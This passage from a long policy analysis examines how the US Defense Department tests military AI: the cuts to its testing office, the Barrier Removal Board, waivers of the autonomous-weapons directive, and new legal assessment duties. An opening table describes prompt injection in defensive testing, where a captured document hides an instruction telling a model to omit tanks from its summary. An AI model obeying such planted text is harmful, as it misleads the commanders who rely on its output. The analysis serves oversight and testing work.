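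| Simulate stress and poor networks | Cut the video feed halfway through a report |
| Run automated attacks | Hide instructions to the model in a captured document |

The last row describes prompt injection, which has no close equivalent in radio testing. An attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line in a document telling it to leave all tanks out of its summary.

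The benchmarks must also establish baselines with open models, according to *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026). This would help testers because they can keep an open model's weights on their own machines and run the unchanged model again next year. If its score rises from 70% to 80%, the test has become easier, and a similar rise for a vendor's new model is not evidence that the new model is better.

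If a company delivers all this, the department will have most of what a good acceptance test needs. The notice requires that the system give "no systemic advantage" to any vendor, but that doesn't make the system's supplier neutral. If the company that builds the harness also sells agents, it would be in the same awkward position as Scale was in 2025. The harness also only produces scores, so someone must decide what score keeps a model off the network and have the authority to enforce that decision as the 30-day deadline approaches.

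A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security called for standard test methods. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. In July 2026, CDAO's public testing page still offered its four general frameworks from 2024. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) presents university research on testing language models before purchase, partly funded by the Director's office and the developmental testers' parent office.

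The US Army War College's pilot project, MilBench, gave commercial models the oral exam that senior officers take at the end of their course. No examiner failed any of them. This is a real achievement, but an exam that every model passes can't help a buyer choose between them. The exam was also designed for people. An officer who talks well about a campaign has usually spent twenty years moving units around, so examiners can assume practical knowledge that they shouldn't assume in a model. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined Donovan, a generative AI system that Scale AI sells to military users, and found it weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography. Newer models may well have overcome these weaknesses, but a planner would still want to test them on tasks such as calculating how long a brigade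 takes to cross a river.

### Has deployment outrun evaluation?

Kane and Chaudhry argued in August 2026 that the Pentagon can't test generative models once and field them for good, because the models do many tasks and change every few months. The Pentagon has multiplied the number of vendors on its most secret networks and set a one-month deadline for new models without adding the staff, computers or methods to check them. It therefore depends on benchmarks that the vendors supply. Kane and Chaudhry also wrote that nobody, inside or outside Maven, can say how many of its identifications during the Iran campaign were correct.

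Some of the article's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. To show that models are unreliable, it cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which models hallucinated on 27 to 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens appeared in April 2025, well before GenAI.mil opened, so its figures describe older models. Google claims that connecting Gemini to documents and web search greatly reduces hallucinations on GenAI.mil. Neither the benchmark nor Google's claim shows how often models hallucinate on the department's own tasks with these connections switched on, which is the rate the department needs.

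The article also repeats the 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts, which concerns image recognition, not language models. A claim that Maven reached 5,000 targets in a day is worded as if the number came from the programme, but it links to a publisher's page for a book about the project. The "nearly 100" programmes that the Director dropped from the oversight list include some that the office merged with others.

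In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry use this as a warning about machines that can fail in ways nobody has identified, but they also point out that the Patriot had undergone decades of testing. The case is good evidence that operators trust automation too much, and it also shows that long testing before fielding can miss critical failures.

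Kane and Chaudhry's central claim holds up despite these objections, largely because the department's own conduct supports it. When CDAO signed contracts with four AI companies in July 2025, it would not tell DefenseScoop whether or how it had vetted their models, and an official said the office would assess risks during prototyping. In March 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for a company to build its test harness. Kane and Chaudhry do not mention that search, though it supports their case better than HalluLens does. Secret evaluations may exist, and the Commerce Department's centre does more than the article suggests, but the Pentagon would have had little reason to seek a test harness if it already had an adequate way to test each new model.

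Although Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, the article proposes faster security approval for models that change often, and a separate test of whether they do what the vendor claims. Universities and federally funded laboratories would run that test on classified data, repeat it for each version, and measure how carefully operators check a model's answers when working at wartime speed. This would give testers more managerial independence than the toolkit or the Scale contract did, especially if Congress funded the testing directly.

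### The case for testing by use

The department instead assumes that people learn what a model is good for by using it. The Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* calls the Iran campaign a test case for the department's AI tools. It quotes Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that these tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" while people decide what to strike.

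There is a good statistical argument for this. If a fault appears once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests would miss it about nine times in ten, but it would appear about 17 times if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users sent one request. Users also ask questions that test writers would not think of, and they submit real documents that contain abbreviations and mistakes. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who wanted more openness about testing, told DefenseScoop that he was "all for" letting people experiment. But before operational use, he wanted a level of confidence based on the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself.

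The 17 faults are useful only if someone notices them. An officer who asks for a summary because there is no time to read the original will struggle to spot its errors. Cooper's statement is about speed, which is easy to observe in use, while checking accuracy requires someone to go back afterwards and establish the right answer. A successful campaign also cannot show how much the AI contributed, because nobody fought the same campaign without it.

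The department could make routine use a much better test of generative models at modest cost. Each week, specialists could check a few hundred randomly chosen answers against the sources. The department could also run what the CSIS researchers call uplift studies, which compare the same task done with and without AI. For example, if 40 planning teams were due to receive a new AI agent, half could get it a month after the others, and graders who didn't know which teams had used it could score both groups' plans.

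Having specialists check a random sample of a tool's answers the following week may be all the testing it needs for drafting memos or sorting maintenance records, since someone can usually correct a bad answer. This approach is much harder to defend for target lists, because an error may first come to light as a strike on the wrong building, before the specialists have checked the sample.

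## Do the testers have the people and the standing to apply the rules?

Somebody has to read the drone's test plan, question its sample sizes and notice if the contractor retrains the detector during a trial. The Director's staff do much of this work for programmes on the oversight list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that staff by more than half in May 2025, less than six months after the 2024 manual came out. In August the Pentagon also moved CDAO, which writes most of its AI guidance, one level down the hierarchy.

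### The order of 27 May 2025

Hegseth explained the cuts in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found that the office was doing redundant work and work that no law required, and that this hindered the quick delivery of the best systems. He told the office to drop this work at once and shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. Its senior executives, the top grade of civil servant, went on leave. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over the Director's duties. Contractors had to stop work within seven days, although the office could ask for some of them back after 60 days.

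Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million to run, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, so this was about four fifths of its budget. Most of the saving had to come from contracts and other spending, because the 96 abolished civilian posts would have cost only about $29 million a year even at $300,000 each.

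The office bought much of its technical expertise from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that also stored the office's test data. The institute's president told staff that the Pentagon had ended all their tasks for the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200, so the office may have lost more contractors than civil servants.

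### How many people the office lost

Published counts of the staff before the order range from 94 to 126. A defence official gave Military Times the lowest figure (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The highest comes from GAO's June 2026 audit, as covered by Breaking Defense (*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*).

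| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 82 civilians and 12 military staff | Military Times |
| 118 | Civilian employees | CBS News |
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts, 20 of them vacant | Breaking Defense |
| 89 | Authorised civilian posts in the six units that GAO's staffing table lists | GAO |

These definitions don't explain why the official counted 82 civilians at work while GAO's figures imply 106. The official may have left out civilians on the services' payrolls, whom Hegseth sent back to their services in his memo.

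Authorised civilian posts fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. The office sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a government-wide pause in November. By September it had regained some posts and was back up to 45 civilian ones, according to Military Times. The memo's total is also 45, but it counts 30 civilians and 15 military staff.

GAO's table shows an uneven recovery. The cyber assessment programme fell from 10 posts to 5, then recovered to 9 by January 2026. The land and expeditionary team, which would probably oversee the Army's drone, fell from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5.

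### What GAO found in June 2026

GAO carried out its audit between January and June 2026. It compared the office's structure and staffing before and after the memo, reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, and interviewed officials from the Director's office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the department's personnel service. The audit covered oversight of weapons testing in general, not AI.

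The most direct evidence came from action officers, who each follow particular programmes for the Director. They told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. For about two months they could not access the test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

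Action officers who have just lost colleagues may be inclined to see harm, but the loss of posts and the interruption in access to data don't depend on their opinion. Military Times notes that the audit identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem, and GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

The oversight list shrank along with the staff. It held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense reports that some programmes came off the list because they were cancelled or merged, and others because the office judged that it no longer needed to oversee them. Still others came off because their testing was finished.

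Changes to the list made some lawmakers suspicious. In August 2025 the Pentagon sent Senator Elizabeth Warren a list of 251 programmes. Two days later the office removed 94 of them from its website and gave the new list a late-July date, according to *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025), a statement from the senator's office. The removals included the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace the Black Hawk helicopter. The Army was still trying to speed that aircraft into service, so completed testing can't explain its removal. The cuts left 157 programmes, so the office must have added some, or counted differently, to reach 173 by the end of September.

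Shortening the list didn't make up for the lost posts. Before the order, the office's four warfare teams had 62 civilian posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per post. In January 2026 they had 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six per post. These figures understate the increase in each post's workload, because contractors had previously done part of the teams' work.

GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and for systems the services want to field quickly. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. As of February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of about 110. Action officers worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational and live fire testing, but GAO did not report that any service had done so. If the Army bought its drone this way, the Director would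 probably never review the test plan.

### What the office lost in rank and publicity

The Director's deputies used to be senior executives, with a standing close to that of a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave their duties to action officers, who also kept their own programmes. The audit found that the senior deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to a letter from lawmakers to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Rank matters when a tester has to tell a general that a successful trial doesn't count because the contractor changed the model partway through. The Director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy jobs into supervisory posts, though still below executive rank.

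The office can also put pressure on a programme by publishing bad results. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press picks up the annual report and Congress then pays attention. DOT&E submitted its fiscal 2025 report to Congress in March 2026. By 31 July, however, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The passage of law that the lawmakers quote requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version, but doesn't require the office to post it online. Even so, a report puts less pressure on a programme manager if journalists can't easily find it.

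Congress has pushed back. The defence act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's legal duties and for support from outside research centres. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. Military Times reports that GAO made no formal recommendations but raised the question of whether Congress should write fast-track programmes into the Director's oversight authority.

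### What became of the AI specialists

Before the cuts, the office had a small group working on AI, including Alexander, its chief learning and AI officer in 2023. A year later, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, three people in the office sponsored the Virginia Tech research on evolving systems: the chief scientist, a software and AI adviser, and the acting head of the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

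The reorganisation abolished that directorate. GAO's staffing table has no row for it, which probably explains much of the gap between 126 posts and 89. Public accounts of the reorganisation do not show where the AI specialists went. Some may have moved to the cyber programme or the new technical director, and others may have left the Pentagon.

The office continued some of its work on AI. Its report to the Senate on the survivability of AI systems and its studies of AI in electronic warfare date from fiscal 2025. But Hegseth signed the memo nearly eight months into that fiscal year, so the old staff may have done most of the work.

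An order to drop everything the law doesn't require was particularly risky for research on test methods. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, acknowledged to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office performed many "unstated functions", including spreading new testing technologies, which he said the services lacked the manpower to do. Working out how to test a model that changes every month is more like that work than like approving a test plan.

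The audit offers only indirect evidence about AI, because the expertise that action officers told GAO they lacked was in electronic warfare. But an officer with six programmes instead of four has less time to ask where the drone's training images came from, and may no longer have a specialist to consult about the answer.

### Do the services already do this work?

The Pentagon defended the cuts, saying they would remove duplication, return the office to its legal role of oversight and show "greater trust" in the services and combatant commands. Opening remarks at a July 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) also supported the cuts, saying the office had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle". The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, had sounded less sure in June, when he told reporters that the cuts would be "a reversal of congressional policy".

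The defence has some merit, since the services' own agencies run the operational tests. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, agreed that the office's scope had grown over the years and that reducing it "might make some sense". He thought the office added value but was burdensome. He also praised its contractors and said he would have liked their skills available in his own Pentagon job.

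But Congress wanted some duplication because each test agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Director's staff help design the tests, make sure the services carry them out properly, and analyse the results.

Two older GAO reviews suggest that the office's oversight was useful. *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 weapon systems and found that this oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. The other review covered 10 programmes that had serious disputes with the office. The office had valid concerns in all 10, and only a few of the disputes had a large effect on cost or schedule. Service officials still complained that the office sometimes asked for more testing than necessary and ignored what programmes could afford. Neither review dealt with learned components.

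A second check of a learned component can be pointless or very useful, depending on what the checkers examine. If the Director's staff ran the Army's test images through the same detector, they would get the same detections and learn almost nothing, but if they asked why none of those images showed snow, they might find a weakness that the Army's testers had missed. Asking such questions takes people who understand training data, and they are harder to replace than people who can run a scoring program.

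Hegseth's claim of redundancy is also hard to check, because the Pentagon has not released the internal review behind it. In August 2025 it told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review, but it did not provide a study. It is also unclear whether the services are ready to be trusted more. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon policies for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. The lawmakers' 2026 letter also refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities, but gives no figures.

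All this would support a smaller office with a clearer job, but not cutting staff before working out how many people the office needed. The Pentagon cut three quarters of the civilian posts, and a year later the office was still analysing how many people its work required.

### The AI office moves down a level

CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion" and says Feinberg wanted to unite AI strategy, development and use under one official and deliver AI faster.

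Jack Shanahan, who led CDAO's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that it would connect AI research more closely with use in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, an arrangement that senior officials reportedly said "impeded its influence". Congress later had the unit report directly to the Secretary.

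The move could help testers in one practical way. The under secretary also oversees developmental testing, so is now in charge of both offices that publish guides on testing AI and could combine the guides. But the under secretary is also responsible for getting AI into use quickly. CDAO never had the Director's independence, and it now has less direct access to the people who could overrule a rushed programme.

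### The responsible AI audit of October 2026

CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, officials told GAO for its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. A 2023 memo authorised 10 posts for the division. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while CDAO was restructuring. The department knew of 378 uses of AI at the time. The services and agencies have their own responsible AI leads, so the division's three staff do not have to review every project, but they can't give many projects much help.

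A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing tasks, including the generative AI toolkit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others had set up their oversight. The gap began before the 2025 cuts and the August move, so neither can have caused it.

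The ten services, agencies and commands in GAO's survey of AI projects also differed in their oversight. Nine had created oversight bodies or begun to, and six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, but three didn't know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Without monitoring, drift in those three systems could go unnoticed.

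Two answers described obstacles that more staff alone would not remove. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Testers face the same problem when a contract doesn't give them access.

GAO's audit is good evidence that the office meant to help people apply the principles is short of staff. It doesn't measure the quality of operational testing, because GAO asked only about oversight and guidance. GAO also warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. The survey closed on 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved CDAO, so the answers don't reflect the effects of the move.

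The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to deal with the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

GAO had earlier recommended that CDAO set a timetable for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and that recommendation is also still open. The department planned to label AI jobs in its records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. Without those labels, the Pentagon will struggle to count its AI specialists or learn how many work in testing.

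## Which testing duties are law, and which can be waived?

Suppose the drone's programme manager is behind schedule and wants to skip the platoon trial. Whether the testers can insist on it depends partly on who made the rule that requires it. Congress sets some rules by statute, and the Defense Department can't waive those unless the statute allows it. The department writes the rest, and its leaders can change or waive them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth created a board with authority to do so, as part of a strategy to speed up military AI.

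| Kind of rule | A testing duty it contains | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Finish operational testing of a major weapon before full-rate production | Congress, or an official to whom the statute gives that power |
| Directive | Test an autonomous weapon realistically, and test it again after changes | The department's top leaders |
| Instruction or manual | Withhold an independent test dataset from the developer | The department's leaders and, since January 2026, the new board |
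| Guidebook | Measure average and worst-case performance separately | The programme manager, by not paying for it |

Even the statutes allow some exceptions. The Secretary can waive live fire tests, for example, by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

The statutes on operational and live fire testing contain nothing specific to learned components. The independent test dataset, the model cards and the triggers for retesting all come from the 2024 manual. For a cheap drone not on the oversight list, even the platoon trial is required only by department policy, so the programme manager could ask the board to waive it.

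The defence act of December 2025 added some narrower protections, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1507 requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests. Section 1512 requires a security policy covering risks such as data poisoning for all the department's AI. These sections do more to protect tests of how well a system withstands attacks than ordinary tests of whether the detector finds trucks.

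### What Directive 3000.09 requires of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's strictest policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), concerns weapons that choose their own targets. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the reconnaissance drone.

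If the Army adds a small warhead, the drone is semi-autonomous when a scout selects each truck before the drone attacks it, and autonomous when the software selects the truck. A drone that can work in either mode counts as autonomous, so the Army can't avoid the stricter rules by adding an option for a scout to select the targets.

Either version must go through verification and validation of its hardware and software, then realistic developmental and operational testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the drone works against an enemy who adapts, for instance by changing camouflage nets. They must also show that it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off the attack or requests operator input if it can't. Failures must be unlikely and their consequences limited.

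The directive does not give a number for "sufficient confidence". It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the research priorities that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees. Testing was therefore mandatory in 2023, but testers had no common standard for deciding whether a system passed.

The services must test these weapons whichever acquisition pathway they use, so on paper a service can't use a fast track to avoid testing an armed drone. The Director oversees the development of test standards and judges whether weapons on the oversight list have met them. The services judge the other weapons themselves.

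An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials, not including the Director, before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the three are the same both times: the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

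Some weapons are exempt from this senior review but must still be tested. They include semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle alone, and systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

After initial operational testing, the services must test "any changes to the system", which would include every monthly retraining of the detector. The directive does not specify how large each test must be, so a service could count an overnight run of the retrained detector on a few hundred images as a test.

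The threshold for a new senior review is higher. A modified weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Suppose they approved the armed drone for deserts and the contractor retrains it for snowy forests. Both the algorithm and the environment have changed, so the Army should probably request a new review. Retraining on more desert images would be harder to classify, because the directive sets no measure of a substantial difference between two algorithms.

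NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This is fair about testing methods, which the directive leaves to other offices. CDAO, for instance, must issue guidance on testing AI in these weapons. But the directive does require the services to design AI-enabled weapons to withstand real-world conditions, attacks and spoofing, and to monitor whether changes call for more testing.

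### Who can waive the directive, and who finds out

Under the directive's own waiver procedure, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA* [National Defense Authorization Act], 2026). The duty to test is in a separate part of the directive, but a waiver removes the review in which senior officials would check that the testing was done.

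Congress has demanded more information about these decisions over time. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the department must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

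The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and the department sends it to the committees, not to the public. Basumallik and colleagues mention no waiver that the department has issued. They also point out a gap in section 1061, which does not require the department to send an update if a waiver lasts longer than it expected. A one-year waiver for the armed drone could therefore continue for five years without a new notice.

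### The strategy of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy, a Department of War memo, orders the department to take a "Wartime Approach to Blockers". It calls for eliminating "blockers to" data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counted testing rules among the obstacles. Without that ending, "blockers to" testing could mean whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of ranges.

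A speech Hegseth gave at SpaceX's headquarters that month has the same ambiguity. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers to these activities were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" and that the department was "blowing up these barriers".

The strategy puts the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in charge of a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board may waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The same under secretary oversees developmental testing and CDAO, and helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. One official is therefore responsible both for the quality of much of the department's testing and for removing tests that slow projects down.

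The board's power to waive Directive 3000.09 is unclear. The directive is not a statute, so it falls within the board's general authority, but under the directive's own terms only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review. The strategy does not resolve this conflict. If the board did waive the directive, section 1061 would require a notice to Congress. That section does not cover a waiver of the 2024 manual, and the strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions. A programme could therefore lose its independent test dataset through a waiver of the manual without anyone outside the department knowing.

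The 30-day target also does not exempt a model from testing or require anyone to deploy one that has failed. Hegseth's order told CDAO to arrange a schedule with vendors that "enables" the department to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. But it also made this a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor could lose a contract for being slow. An official who delays a new model to finish a test will have to explain the missed target.

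Hegseth also told CDAO to measure deployment speed, use of AI systems, their effect on missions, and the "objectivity" of models. CDAO must rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on the usage and impact figures. The impact figures would include the detector's errors only if CDAO decides to count them.

### Is delay the greater risk?

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race. Commercial models improve quickly, so a military that spends months approving each one will always use old technology. He wants units to try AI in the field, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". On this view, delay also harms people, and that harm doesn't appear in test reports.

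The drone example shows why this argument is strong. Suppose the enemy has adopted new nets and the current detector finds only 45 of every 100 trucks. The contractor offers an update that will find 80 if the retraining worked, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it went wrong and the update will find only 20. On average, the update would find 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 trucks. A platoon that waited two months for a full test would, during that time, miss an average of 29 more trucks in every 100 than if it used the untested update.

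But the Army could test the update in a day or so, instead of taking two months or skipping the test. It could put nets over 50 of its own trucks and run the update on video of them. A good version would find about 40 of the trucks and a faulty one about 10, so testers could tell them apart. The example supports quick tests, with longer ones running while troops use the system, much more strongly than it supports waivers.

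Whether skipping the longer test is justified also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the detector on an unarmed drone wrongly draws a box around a school bus, a scout can ignore it. If the armed version attacks on its own, the same mistake could kill children, and a test on 50 trucks would not measure how often the detector makes it. Hegseth's side would have to show both that the new detector finds more trucks and that such errors are rare, which usually takes more testing.

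The board also weakens the position of anyone who wants to test. A minimum standard is useful because programme managers know about it in advance and budget for it. If a board meets every month to remove requirements, the standard becomes negotiable. A programme manager can leave the platoon trial out of the schedule and then tell the board there is no time for it, and the testers have to defend the trial each time.

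Deciding well on a waiver also requires someone who knows which faults the cancelled test would probably have revealed, and the department has been losing the testers and contracting staff who could judge that. With more testers and ready-made datasets, a programme could have both oversight and speed, which Hegseth's strategy treats mainly as opposites.

In the strategy's defence, waivers existed long before 2026, and some requirements should be waived. A drone team that has to prove the same thing to three offices should be able to ask someone to cancel two of the reviews. The board would be easier to defend if it had to record what each waived test was meant to find, name the person who accepted the risk and tell the Director.

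### Section 1533 and its assessment team

Three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, a law took effect that calls for a more deliberate approach. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the department to form a team to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements, compliance with ethical principles and time periods for validating models. It must also explain how the department can use assessments by other agencies, such as the Commerce Department's AI centre.

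| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Form the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

It is not publicly clear whether the department formed the team on time. The law requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days but does not require a public announcement. In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues described the June deadline but did not say whether the department had met it.

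The head of CDAO leads the team. The other members represent the chief information officers, the AI leads of the services and commands, the services' acquisition executives and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Neither the Director nor any operational test agency is on the list, though the Secretary may add other offices, which could include the Director's. Unless the Secretary does so, the people who build, buy and run AI will write the standards for judging it. Part of the team's stated purpose is to enable "rapid development or procurement".

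The team must set levels of assessment based on "ultimate use case-based risk". The principle is sensible, but Congress did not specify how many levels to set, how to measure risk or what each level should require. Basumallik and colleagues understand why Congress set no performance thresholds, since these could soon be out of date, but think it should have given more guidance on terms like "use case-based risk".

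The law's definition of a "major" system could also leave out dangerous ones. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet other conditions. GenAI.mil easily has enough users. The drone would have too few if its only users were 60 trained operators in one brigade. So would a targeting tool used by 80 analysts, even if it influenced thousands of strikes. The team's guidelines could still cover such systems, but the duty to finish assessments by January 2028 would not apply to them.

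The timetable fits poorly with the 30-day target. A vendor releasing a model every month could release 18 between January 2026 and the framework's deadline in June 2027. By January 2028, an assessment from the previous June could be seven versions out of date. The framework might address this by having each assessment expire after a set period or a major update. But section 1533 does not stop the department from using a system that has not been assessed, or one that did badly in its assessment.

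### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security users of AI. Like Hegseth's strategy, it calls for rapid access to the newest models, but it also requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Because it is a presidential order, a Pentagon board presumably can't waive it, but a president can replace it at any time.

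The memorandum's assurance section requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of the definitions would help the drone's testers. Reliability is the ability to perform as required under given conditions, such as finding uncovered trucks in daylight. Robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions, so a tester could cite it in asking to test a desert detector in snow. It sets no minimum level for either reliability or robustness.

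Another provision addresses one of the worst problems in testing hosted models, which is that a vendor can change a model after its test without telling the government. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the department enforced this, testers would at least know when their results no longer applied.

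In the memorandum, Trump told the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. Kane and Chaudhry were therefore partly wrong to complain that it named no office to carry out assurance. But the memorandum does not assign anyone to run the tests or mention the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Two White House officials were to review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so the public may never see them. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

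Trump also gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

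One dispute over the revision is whether targeting software is itself a weapon system, and the outcome could affect testers more than any new test method. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as one. If the department agreed, software like Maven could come under the directive's testing rules. Currently, the department can treat such software as a decision aid as long as a person selects the target, even if that person has only seconds to check the software's choice.

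### What the fiscal 2027 defence bill would change

Congress could settle some of these questions by moving duties from department policy into law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. The bill was still before Congress in early December, so any of its provisions could change.

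The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make deployment within 30 days a legal objective for shared platforms such as GenAI.mil, but not for software for a single weapon. CDAO would have to keep a registry of each model's versions and performance. The process would also have to comply with "all applicable requirements for test and evaluation", so the deadline would not override the test rules. However, if the board had already waived a rule in the manual, CDAO could argue that the rule was no longer applicable. The required metrics cover only how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model.

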